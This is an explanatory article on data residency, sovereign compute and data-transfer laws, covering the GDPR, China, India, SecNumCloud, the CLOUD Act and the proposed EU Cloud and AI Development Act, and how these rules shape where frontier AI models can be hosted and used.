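# Data residency and sovereign compute rules as constraints on access to frontier AI models

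## What it means to keep data and computing inside a country

Data residency means that an organization handles data in a named territory because a law, a contract or its own policy requires it. For a database, this depends largely on where the disks are. AI models complicate it because running a trained model on an input (inference), such as a confidential file to be summarized, takes specialized processors that may be in a different country from the disks.

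Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, come from a few firms, mostly American, which serve them from a limited number of places. A hospital or ministry that must keep its data in the country can use such a model only if someone runs it there on acceptable terms. Rules about where data is kept therefore partly determine who can use which models. Governments have also turned their attention to sovereign compute, meaning computing capacity over which a state has some control through location, ownership, operation or the supply of chips.

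Officials and vendors use the word "sovereignty" for quite different promises. Haakon Huynh, in *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* (2026), complains that the undefined term strains budgets while "meaning little enough to justify almost anything". The differences are easier to see by following a single request.

### The path of one request

Suppose a doctor in a German hospital uploads a discharge letter as a PDF and asks a hosted model to summarize it. OpenAI's documentation is detailed enough to trace most of the letter's path through its services. The company sells access to its models through ChatGPT, a finished application, and through an API, which lets the hospital's own software send requests.

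The letter leaves the hospital encrypted. The provider's server decrypts it, and from then on whoever controls the provider's machines could in principle read it. The provider also checks the account and picks a site to process the request. This routing step needs little of the letter's content, but it determines where the later steps happen. Under global routing, the request goes to whichever site has capacity, in any country. Using a regional address does not always keep the request in that region. Telnyx, a smaller provider, normally sends a request to the GPU region nearest the address the customer calls, but moves it to another region during a failure or a shortage of capacity. The customer's storage setting does not affect where the request is sent.

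Ordinary processors (CPUs) then extract the text from the PDF, including the patient's name and diagnosis. The text goes to graphics processors (GPUs), which hold the model and generate the reply. This stage is processing, but it can also involve temporary storage. According to *Your data*, OpenAI's guide to data handling on its API, the GPU machines may keep encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours so that they can be reused for further questions about the same letter.

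The reply travels back to the doctor. ChatGPT saves the conversation and the file, and OpenAI makes backups of both. By default, OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, which can contain prompts, replies and the results of automated classifiers. Customers who want residency outside the United States must first get approval for a different arrangement, which in most cases keeps their content out of these logs. Billing records, logins and usage statistics form a separate stream of data.

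The table shows where each step may take place under OpenAI's two European offers. It draws on the API guide and on OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* and *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

| Step | ChatGPT with European inference residency | API with European processing |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption | May occur elsewhere, as non-GPU processing | In the region |
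| Authentication and routing | May occur elsewhere | Account data and metadata may leave the region |
| Text extraction from the PDF | May occur elsewhere | In the region, on supported services |
| Inference on GPUs | In the region | In the region |
| Saved conversations and files | In the region, with backups | In the region, where the service saves anything |
| Billing and usage data | May be elsewhere | May be elsewhere |

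A hospital that chose ChatGPT with inference residency could truthfully say that the model ran in Europe, but not that the discharge letter stayed there, because a CPU in another country might have opened the PDF. OpenAI states on its help page that inference residency does not keep all processing in the region. "Europe" in these offers means the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so a hospital required to keep records in Germany would need something narrower. If the doctor's request triggers a web search or calls an outside application, the other company's terms apply to the information sent there.

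### Four separate requirements

Buyers and lawmakers who ask for data to "stay in the country" may have any of four things in mind:

- **Storage residency:** saved content stays on disks in the territory.
- **Inference residency:** the model also runs on processors in the territory.
- **Local operation:** the people who administer the machines work in the territory, for an employer there.
- **Freedom from foreign legal orders:** no foreign court or agency can compel the provider to hand over data.

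*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) similarly distinguishes data localization from data sovereignty. A localization law can require a company to store data inside the country, but foreign firms may still access and manage it.

Providers often offer storage residency without inference residency. OpenAI offers API customers storage in ten regions but regional processing in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A Canadian or Japanese hospital can store its files in its own country while GPUs abroad process them, and OpenAI reserves the right to hold content temporarily outside the region in such cases. European ChatGPT customers were in the same position until OpenAI added in-region GPU inference in January 2026, according to the dated notes in *Introducing data residency in Europe*.

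Inference residency does not require local staff. An administrator in Seattle can manage a GPU in Frankfurt. OpenAI defines inference residency by where the GPU runs, and this definition does not specify who can log in, install updates or change permissions. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) contrasts the older, territorial idea of sovereignty with a newer "sovereignty by control", which depends on who can administer, access and approve.

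Encryption can make up for some of the missing control. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* treats key management as crucial, because encrypted data is unreadable to anyone without authorization. OpenAI lets API customers encrypt saved content with keys they manage themselves. These keys protect the stored copy but do much less during inference, when the model normally has to process readable text.

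Freedom from foreign orders is the hardest of the four to obtain because states can claim authority on grounds other than location. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, describes the territorial principle, under which a state claims jurisdiction over data centers on its soil, and the nationality principle, under which it claims jurisdiction over companies headquartered there and, through them, their data centers abroad. A state may also make a claim because a data center stores its citizens' data.

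Microsoft's position in France illustrates the nationality principle. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, about data the company receives from a central purchasing body for schools and town halls. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reported that Carniaux, under oath, could not guarantee that the data would never reach the US government. heise online's *Not sovereign* reported the same admission. His admission concerned what American law might compel and is not evidence that Microsoft had handed over any data.

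The case of OVHcloud, the largest French cloud company, suggests that using a European provider solves only part of the problem. In April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to give Canada's federal police data on the customers behind four IP addresses. The data was in France, Britain and Australia. heise online's *Canadian Court* describes how the order conflicted with a 1968 French law that forbids companies from giving foreign authorities economically sensitive information outside official channels, with penalties of up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000. The French authorities confirmed that the law applied and offered to speed up a formal request, but the judge upheld the order in September 2025.

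The court reasoned that OVHcloud had a "virtual presence" in Canada because it runs data centers there and its website presents a single global business. It gave the French law little weight because France rarely enforces it. In *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), the Canadian lawyer David Fraser says the decision is badly wrong. He argues that the court's precedent differs from this case because it involved the website Craigslist, which had already agreed to comply with a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud did not accept Canadian jurisdiction. Fraser also argues that the subsidiary's help in an earlier police investigation showed that it was cooperating, not that it controlled its parent's records.

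Fraser's point about the precedent is serious, but the exposure is real while the order stands. In July 2026 Canadian authorities charged both companies with failing to comply and obstruction of justice. OVHcloud (2026) intends to contest the charges. The order covered subscriber details and metadata but not the content of communications, so it would not have covered the text of a patient's letter. OVHcloud also had its own government's support, which an American provider facing an American order would not have. Choosing a domestic provider removes one obvious route for foreign orders, but orders can still come from any country where the provider does business.

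### Closed and open-weight models

The model discussed so far is closed, meaning that its developer keeps the trained parameters and offers the model only as a service, as with OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The hospital can choose among the locations offered, but it cannot add one. If the developer has not put a given model on GPUs in Europe, the hospital cannot have it run there by changing its own software.

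Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1. The hospital could install the model on a server in its own basement and keep decryption, text extraction, inference, logs and backups on machines run by its own staff. This could meet all four requirements, or very nearly, in one building. A German court could still demand the records, but a foreign court would have no outside provider to demand them from.

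For this independence, the hospital has to buy the processors and employ people who can keep the system secure and up to date. S&P Global says that computing on an organization's own premises, or in a private cloud, can give strong guarantees of sovereignty but needs heavy investment, and may not match the performance and range of services of the largest cloud companies. The hospital is also limited to the models that developers choose to release in this form. Singh and Sengupta note that updates and links to external services may gradually introduce foreign dependencies into a model that began as a sovereign one.

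Open weights do not by themselves determine where a model runs. Many organizations will rent GPUs instead of buying them, and a hospital that runs an open-weight model on an American company's cloud still faces questions about routing, staff and legal orders. But if the cloud company raises its prices or withdraws from the region, the hospital can move the same model to another host, which a user of a closed model cannot do without the developer's agreement.

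### Three levels of compute sovereignty

The hospital's options depend on what its country has. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI computing capacity is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips. The paper applies this scheme to nine leading public cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which hold about 70 percent of the world market.

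Cloud regions with AI chips are geographically concentrated, but many are in Europe. The researchers counted 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, connected data centers, and found AI chips in 132 of them, spread over 33 countries. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 27 of these are in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China, and that Brazil is the only host country in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to inference, which may be enough for a hospital that wants to use a model but not train one. The census counts regions, not chips, so the similar totals for the European Union and the United States do not imply similar capacity.

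If sovereignty requires a domestic owner as well as domestic territory, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. American companies run 87 of the 132 AI-equipped regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Even if all six European-owned regions were in the EU, foreign firms would own at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions. Hawkins and colleagues caution that the census leaves out smaller local providers, which may contribute a good deal in their home markets. Britain also has significant capacity on its soil, but overseas companies own or control much of it, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

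Nearly everyone depends on someone else for chips. Most of the accelerators in the census came from Nvidia, an American company, and manufacturers in Taiwan produced the vast majority of them. American and Chinese cloud companies are investing in chips of their own design to reduce the risk of this dependence.

Which level matters depends on the concern. Territory makes storage and inference residency possible. Ownership most directly affects exposure to legal orders and whether a foreign company could withdraw the service. The chip vendor does not normally see a prompt, so the hospital's data protection officer can largely ignore that level, but a health ministry planning capacity for the next ten years cannot. Hawkins and colleagues therefore do not name a single right level. The choice depends on a government's aims, and each option has drawbacks. Attracting data centers, for example,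 makes supply more secure but uses energy, water and land.

### Access, control and oversight

Any government or organization that adopts a location rule faces three questions.

A rule that requires only data to be stored in the country leaves most hosted models available. One that requires local inference limits users to the models and features that a provider runs in the region. A ban on any exposure to foreign legal orders may rule out the main American providers altogether.

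*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI can increase domestic control over infrastructure, data and the local deployment of models, but that they often rearrange a customer's dependencies. Any gain in control has to be checked against the particular threat, whether that is a foreign subpoena, a remote administrator or a supplier cutting off supply.

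The provider of a closed AI model can watch for misuse, keep records and cut off a customer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the point of inference, and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. Those that rely on a hosting platform become less effective once users run open-weight models on their own hardware. A hospital that runs a model on its own server keeps its discharge letters away from foreign courts, but it also becomes the only party able to notice if someone misuses the model.

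## Laws that restrict where data goes and who may process it

Few of these laws mention AI models. They regulate the transfer, storage or processing of data, or the purchase of cloud services, so a hospital or bank has to work out how they apply to the prompts it sends to a model. Some laws let data leave the territory under certain conditions. Data localization laws require certain data to be kept in the territory, although several of them also permit processing abroad. The strictest terms usually come from governments as customers. A government can reject a provider because of who owns it as well as where its servers are.

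### The GDPR permits transfers on conditions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, imposes no general duty to keep personal data in Europe, although buyers often treat it as a localization law. CNPD's *Chapter V*, the Luxembourg regulator's copy of the relevant text, sets out the conditions under which data may go to a "third country", a country outside the European Economic Area.

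Suppose the German hospital from the previous section wants to send its discharge letter to a model in Virginia. It would work through the articles roughly in this order:

1. **Adequacy (Article 45).** The hospital checks whether the European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. If so, the transfer needs no specific authorization. For the United States, the decision covers only companies that have certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.
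2. **Safeguards (Article 46).** Without an adequacy decision, the hospital and the provider can sign standard contractual clauses approved by the Commission. Patients must still have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies.
3. **Exceptions (Article 49).** Failing that, the hospital could rely on a patient's explicit consent or on a medical emergency. Public authorities cannot use the consent exception when they exercise public powers, and asking every patient would be impractical for a tool that doctors use all day.
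4. **Onward transfers (Article 44).** If global routing then sends the letter from Virginia to a site in India, the conditions apply again to that step.

The hospital also needs a legal basis for processing health data and a contract with the provider, as it would if the model ran in Munich. If the hospital meets these conditions, it can lawfully send the prompt to the United States.

Standard clauses have been harder to rely on since July 2020, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems against Facebook. The judgment, known as Schrems II, struck down Privacy Shield, a framework for transatlantic data transfers. The court had struck down its predecessor, Safe Harbor, in 2015. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both decisions to US surveillance practices that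 fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress. The court left the standard clauses in force, but because a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency, exporters have to examine the destination country's law. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*, describes the same duty for transfers within a corporate group. The exporter assesses the level of protection, then considers extra measures or suspends the transfer.

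Those extra measures are hard to apply to inference because a model normally has to process unencrypted text, for example to summarize a letter. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted strong encryption as an effective measure if the keys stay in Europe. But it could not think of an effective technical measure for cases where a cloud provider needs unencrypted data and is in a country whose authorities have excessive powers.

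The Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission adopted in July 2023, removed most of this difficulty for transfers to the United States. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, asked the EU's General Court to annul it and lost in September 2025. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the General Court pointed out that a new Data Protection Review Court supervises American signals intelligence after the fact. IAPP's *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework* reports that the judges also noted the Commission can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if necessary. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025.

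Since the General Court's ruling, the US Supreme Court has decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Federal Trade Commission may no longer be independent of the president. The agency enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent supervision of data protection. noyb, the group Schrems founded, sees major implications in the ruling, as it explains in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. Officials who run the framework in Washington and Brussels disagree. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that they told a congress in November 2026 that the ruling does not threaten the framework's core functions. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, and the Court of Justice will make the final decision. The framework was still in force at the time of the congress,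 but it still seems fair to call it politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington, as Nash (2025) does in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*.

If the EU-US Data Privacy Framework were annulled, most companies would go back to standard contractual clauses and a difficult assessment, but the German hospital could be worse off. Article 49(5) of the GDPR lets member states restrict exports of specific categories of data to countries without an adequacy decision. Section 393 of Germany's Social Code Book V allows healthcare providers to process health data in the cloud only in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, in states with equivalent status, or in a country with an adequacy decision. On that wording, annulment would bar the hospital from processing its letters in the cloud in the US, even with standard clauses in place.

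### Statutes that require data to stay

Under China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle more than a set volume of personal information must store it in the country. They need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China to send it abroad. Companies that handle less can often use a standard contract or a certificate instead.

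Under the March 2024 rules, an ordinary company needs the assessment once it has exported the sensitive personal information of more than 10,000 people in a year, or other personal information on more than a million. Medical records count as sensitive, so a chain of private clinics that sent discharge letters to a foreign model would need at least a contract or certificate from the outset. A busy chain could pass 10,000 patients within weeks and then need the assessment.

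Russia's rule mainly governs the initial collection of personal data. Since September 2015, companies that collect personal data from Russian citizens have had to record and store it in databases in Russia. The authorities blocked LinkedIn in November 2016 for failing to comply. An amendment in force since July 2025 forbids companies from using foreign databases to record or store this data when they collect it. Companies can still send data abroad afterwards if they notify the regulator, which can prohibit the transfer. A Russian firm could therefore, at least in principle, send an existing customer file to a foreign model, but a foreign chatbot would have more difficulty collecting the same details directly from Russian users.

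India's payment rule is much narrower but more firmly worded. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India told payment companies to store all data about the payment systems they operate only in India, except for the foreign leg of international transactions. Its later guidance permits processing abroad if the company deletes the foreign copy and brings the data back within one business day or 24 hours of processing the payment, whichever is earlier. The bank enforced the rule in 2021 by barring American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new customers in India.

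The 24-hour limit would make logging the main problem for a hosted model. On a plain reading, a card company could send a disputed transaction to GPUs in Singapore. But OpenAI may keep abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, which would break the limit if the logs were held in Singapore. The card company would need either logs stored in India or zero data retention. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after responding, subject to stated exceptions.

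Indonesia's Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public bodies to manage, process and store their data in the country. Private companies may do this abroad if the Indonesian authorities can still supervise them effectively, although banks must follow their own regulators' rules. A retailer that meets this condition can use a model hosted in Singapore, but a ministry needs inference to run in Indonesia. The regulation makes an exception where suitable storage technology is not available in the country. It is unclear whether a ministry could use this exception just because no Indonesian data center serves the model it wants.

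### SecNumCloud and the American procurement rules

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to cloud services. Version 3.2 of the requirements, published in March 2022, adds legal criteria to the technical ones:

- The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU, and administer the service from there.
- Its registered office, central administration and main establishment must be in an EU member state.
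- No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of the capital or voting rights, and such shareholders together may hold no more than 39 percent.
- Subcontractors from outside the EU must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, and the provider must be able to run the service without depending on them.

Microsoft and Amazon cannot qualify in their own names, even if they build data centers around Paris. A qualified service can offer an American model only if the model's developer lets a European company that meets the ownership rules run it. Some sovereign clouds are set up for this arrangement. Providers don't have to seek the qualification, so its effect depends on whether buyers require it. A French law of May 2024 requires state bodies that place particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud to choose a service protected against access by foreign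 public authorities.

The United States also sets location rules for its own agencies. Its main civilian scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), sets security controls for cloud services that federal agencies use, regardless of who owns the provider. For the most sensitive unclassified systems, its High baseline (Revision 5) confines data, processing and services to the United States or places under US jurisdiction. At the Moderate level, agencies largely decide the location themselves.

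The Defense Department grades cloud services by impact level: 2 for public information, 4 for controlled unclassified information, 5 for more sensitive unclassified data and national security systems, and 6 for data classified up to secret. Its contract rules require companies to keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas unless the data is on the department's own premises or a contracting officer approves another location in writing. Levels 4 and 5 restrict access to "US persons", broadly citizens and permanent residents.

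A 2025 case showed how a provider could meet a location rule while relying on staff abroad. ProPublica reported in July that Microsoft had engineers in China helping to maintain Defense Department systems. Americans with security clearances, whom the company called digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands, often without the expertise to judge them. The data and the escorts were in the United States. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days.

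These rules rarely limit American agencies' access to frontier models, because most developers of those models are American and run large domestic data centers. A European government that writes similar rules excludes most of the developers.

### The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed a common European version of such rules on 3 June 2026, but it is not yet law. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* file sets out that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an equal say in the decision. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported on 11 November that Parliament had presented a report on the proposal. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still classed it as legislation in progress, so the terms below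 may change.

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) argues from market share. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three non-EU companies control more than 70 percent. The Commission also concedes that data localization only partly met public bodies' needs, and that the Data Privacy Framework does not remove concerns about dependence on foreign providers.

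The remedy is a scale of four "Union assurance levels". The table lists the criteria that matter most for hosted models, taken from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Provider's own, then a national authority | Independent audit, then a national authority | As level 2 | As level 2 |
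| **Customer data** | In the EU unless the public body requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | In the EU without exception if sensitive |
| **Staff** | No general location rule | In the EU | In the EU, and EU citizens | As level 3 |
| **Control from outside the EU** | Allowed | Allowed, with proof of safeguards | Forbidden, except from approved countries | Forbidden |
| **Foreign software** | No general restriction | Audits of security-relevant source code, and a plan for replacing the vendor | As level 2 | No foreign control over its development |

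Member states would first assess which public-sector activities help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, justice and defense, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. Contracting authorities could then buy only recognized services for those activities. Public bodies would use level 1 for everything else. They could make exceptions to these rules only if no recognized service or reasonable alternative exists, if a similar tender in the previous year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more.

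A public hospital could therefore be at level 2 or above if its government identified its work as important to public order. A private hospital could choose to make a similar assessment, and the Commission could later require one. The regulation would apply a year after entering into force. Governments would have that year to make their assessments, and a body that had to change provider could take up to 12 months more.

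The proposal covers cloud services, and whether it applies to a model reached through an API is partly a matter of interpretation. The Research Service's briefing counts cloud-hosted applications as cloud services. The annexes also suggest that auditors ask for model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model, which is some evidence that the Commission had AI services in mind. If hosted models are covered, each level would restrict them differently.

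Level 1 requires metadata and telemetry to stay in the EU as well as content, which makes it harder for an American company with an Irish subsidiary to meet than it looks. OpenAI's European API option lets account data and metadata leave the region, so it would fall short unless the public body explicitly required such an arrangement. Under Level 2, data generated by using the service also may not leave the EU under any circumstances, or be used to train AI systems operated by foreign entities. This would apparently cover abuse-monitoring logs, which developers rely on to detect misuse.

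Level 2 also requires a foreign-controlled provider to show that access to customer data by a third country "is prevented". If auditors accepted technical controls and staff separation as proof, the large American providers could qualify. If auditors required certainty that no American order for access could succeed, it is hard to see how any of them could qualify. The Irish law firm William Fry argues in *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* that the requirements a provider can meet depend less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction.

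At level 3, the Commission could admit providers from "associated" countries. Such a country would need an adequacy decision, an open market for European cloud services and equivalent access to its public procurement. It could not have measures that allow it to obtain data in conflict with EU law, force a provider to disrupt its service, or impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States would meet the adequacy condition as long as the Data Privacy Framework remains in force, but its powers to demand data and control exports make it doubtful that it would meet the others.

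Level 4 bars any foreign entity from controlling the design, maintenance or evolution of the software, but it is unclear whether a trained model counts as software. The annexes exclude hardware, so Nvidia's chips would not disqualify a service. The proposal uses the definition of software in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which refers to computer code. Model parameters are numbers that code loads and runs, and lawyers could argue either way. If parameters count as software, a closed American model would fail level 4 even in a French-owned data center with French staff. An open-weight model might pass if a European company took over its maintenance.

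According to the Research Service, several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue that it is too weak. They object that the Commission treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security risk, and they predict that the rules will probably preserve the status quo. *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), from the Commission's quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, records a negative second opinion on the supporting analysis. The Board later let a version submitted on 30 April go ahead.

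### Why a server in Frankfurt does not settle the matter

SecNumCloud and the higher assurance levels include ownership criteria because a foreign government can demand data without physical access to the server. The territorial and nationality principles of jurisdiction can both apply to the same machine. Germany has authority over a data center in Frankfurt because of its location, and the United States can also claim authority if an American company runs it.

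*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* estimates how common this overlap is. American companies operate 18 percent of the non-US data center projects in its dataset, but those projects account for 48 percent of the investment value. Among projects reported to have AI uses, the American share of investment value is 56 percent. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. They also note that whether a legal claim gives a government control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

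The US claim is based on the CLOUD Act of March 2018. The act grew out of a dispute over a 2013 warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, ruling that the warrant power did not extend to data held abroad. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider of communications or remote computing services must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. The law applies to any such provider under US jurisdiction, which can include a European company with enough business in the United States.

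Suppose the hospital uses an American provider's chat application, and the discharge letter is in a saved conversation stored in Frankfurt. To get the content, American investigators need a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause. They serve it on the company in the United States, and an employee there or in Germany retrieves the file. Retention can matter more than location for this kind of order, because a provider that runs the model but keeps no copy of the prompt or reply has nothing to retrieve.

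Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately lets US intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without an individual warrant for each target. This power was central to Schrems II, and a provider would remain subject to it even if it moved its servers to Europe.

Under GDPR Article 48, by contrast, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data "may only be recognised or enforceable in any manner" if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, a provider can sometimes still comply if it has another lawful ground for the transfer, but the order itself is not one. A provider that complies without a lawful ground risks a fine of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover, but it risks contempt of court in the United States if it refuses.

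Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data such as engineering drawings or anonymized statistics. Cloud providers must take adequate measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. When no treaty covers a foreign order, Article 32 is more flexible than Article 48 of the GDPR. A provider may comply if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific, proportionate and reasoned, and if a court there can review the provider's objection and take into account interests protected by EU law. The provider must hand over only the minimum permissible and normally tell the customer first.

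Governments can remove such conflicts by treaty. The CLOUD Act allows agreements under which each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers, and it gives providers a specific right to challenge an order that would breach a partner country's law. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements with the United States, and the EU opened negotiations in 2019. Without an agreement, a provider has to ask an American judge to weigh the foreign law against the needs of the investigation. The OVHcloud case in Ontario showed that a court may give little weight to a foreign prohibition that the foreign government rarely enforces.

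China's data laws also include blocking rules, which forbid companies to give foreign courts or law enforcement agencies data stored in China without official approval. Companies with staff and assets in China face penalties for violations. Chinese law also compels Chinese companies to cooperate with government requests for data held abroad. A European ministry that rented a Chinese company's cloud to avoid American orders would make its data subject to Chinese requests instead.

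### Customer-held keys and promises to litigate

Providers respond to these concerns with technical controls and contractual promises. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and revoke access at any time. If served with an order, Microsoft could then hand over only unreadable files. The CLOUD Act does not require a provider to decrypt data for which it has no key.

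Encryption works well for an archive of discharge letters but offers little protection during inference, because the model needs readable text. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by processing data in a sealed area of memory that the cloud operator cannot ordinarily inspect. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker and the software inside the sealed area, which the model's developer supplies if the model is closed.

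According to Stanford HAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. The researchers read these promises as an implicit, and in some cases explicit, admission that US jurisdiction still applies. A court challenge can narrow or delay an order, but an American judge decides the outcome, and a secrecy order may prevent the provider from warning the customer. Compensation is paid only after confidential data, such as a patient's diagnosis, has been disclosed.

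The practical importance of this is uncertain. Amazon's cloud division said in 2025 that, since it began reporting such figures in 2020, it had not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. That is reassuring about ordinary criminal investigations, but less so for a defense ministry, which has to consider what an unfriendly government could do during a dispute. A clinic with routine records might reasonably accept the risk, while the ministry may need a provider with no American parent.

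### The rules compared

The table shows how each rule applies to a hosted model. Most of the legal texts refer to transfer or processing rather than inference, so the inference column is an interpretation. For European rules, "abroad" means outside the EU or the European Economic Area. The table omits the CLOUD Act because that law does not restrict where anyone keeps data.

| Rule | Data covered | Storage abroad | Inference abroad | Who must comply |
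|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Chapter V | Personal data | Yes, on conditions | Yes, on the same conditions | Organizations subject to the GDPR and their processors |
| Germany, Social Code Book V, Section 393 | Health and social data in the cloud | Only in equivalent states or countries with an adequacy decision | Same limits | Healthcare providers, health insurers and their processors |
| China's data laws | Personal information and "important data" | Extra copy only, for critical operators and large handlers | Often after an assessment, contract or certificate | Companies handling data in China, with heavier duties for critical and large ones |
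| Russia's localization law | Personal data of Russian citizens | After collection, as an additional copy | Apparently yes, after notice to the regulator | Companies that collect the data |
| India's payment-data rule | Payment system data | No, except for the foreign leg of a transaction | Yes, with prompt deletion of the foreign copy | Payment system operators |
| Indonesia, Regulation 71 | Public bodies' data | No, unless storage technology is unavailable at home | No | Public bodies and institutions acting for them |
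| SecNumCloud | Customer data in a qualified service | No | No | Providers that seek the qualification |
| FedRAMP High | The most sensitive unclassified federal data | Only under US jurisdiction | Only under US jurisdiction | Cloud providers serving federal agencies at this level |
| US defense cloud rules | Defense Department data | Only on its own premises or with written permission | Same limits | Defense cloud contractors |
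| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | Public bodies' customer data, metadata and telemetry | Only if the public body requires it, and never for sensitive data at level 4 | Same limits | Public buyers, and providers seeking recognition |

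## Which models and features each region gets

A hospital that concludes its inference must stay in Europe still has to find a provider that runs a suitable model there. Availability depends on the model and even the version. Amazon's cloud offered EU-only processing for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, but not for Fable 5.1, which followed in September.

### How customers choose where a model runs

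OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their own models. The cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) offer models from several developers. All five companies let customers limit where inference runs, but some limits are much narrower than others.

| Provider | Narrowest option | Wider territory | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
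| OpenAI | United States or United Arab Emirates | Europe | Global processing |
| Anthropic | United States | None | Global routing, the default |
| Amazon Bedrock | In-region: one cloud region | Geographic: US, EU, Japan or Australia | Global |
| Microsoft Foundry | Regional: one cloud region | Data zone: US, EU or Asia-Pacific | Global |
| Google | Regional endpoint: a country or a wider area, depending on the model | Multi-region endpoint: US or EU | Global endpoint |

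Bedrock customers choose where a request can be processed through the model name they call. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, a plain name keeps the request in the cloud region the customer called, such as Frankfurt. The prefix "eu" lets Amazon move the request among its EU regions, and "global" lets it use any commercial region worldwide. Not every model has all three options.

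When Microsoft's customers set up a model, they choose a deployment type, which determines where inference runs. A regional deployment runs in one region, a data-zone deployment can run anywhere in the zone, and a global deployment can run in any Microsoft region that has the model. Stored data stays in the customer's part of the world under every type. In the summer of 2026 Microsoft added a data zone for Asia and the Pacific, so customers there can now use recent OpenAI models without global routing. A Japanese hospital's files may still be processed outside Japan if it uses that zone.

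Google Cloud commits to keeping inference for a regional endpoint within the country or larger jurisdiction that the region belongs to, but not necessarily within the region itself. In Europe, the boundary depends on the model. When a customer calls the Frankfurt endpoint, some models run in Germany, while others may run anywhere in the EU. Google also has multi-region endpoints for the United States and the EU. *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI* (Lyall and Li, 2026) describes these as a middle ground because Google can shift traffic when one region fails or reaches capacity, without sending it out of the territory.

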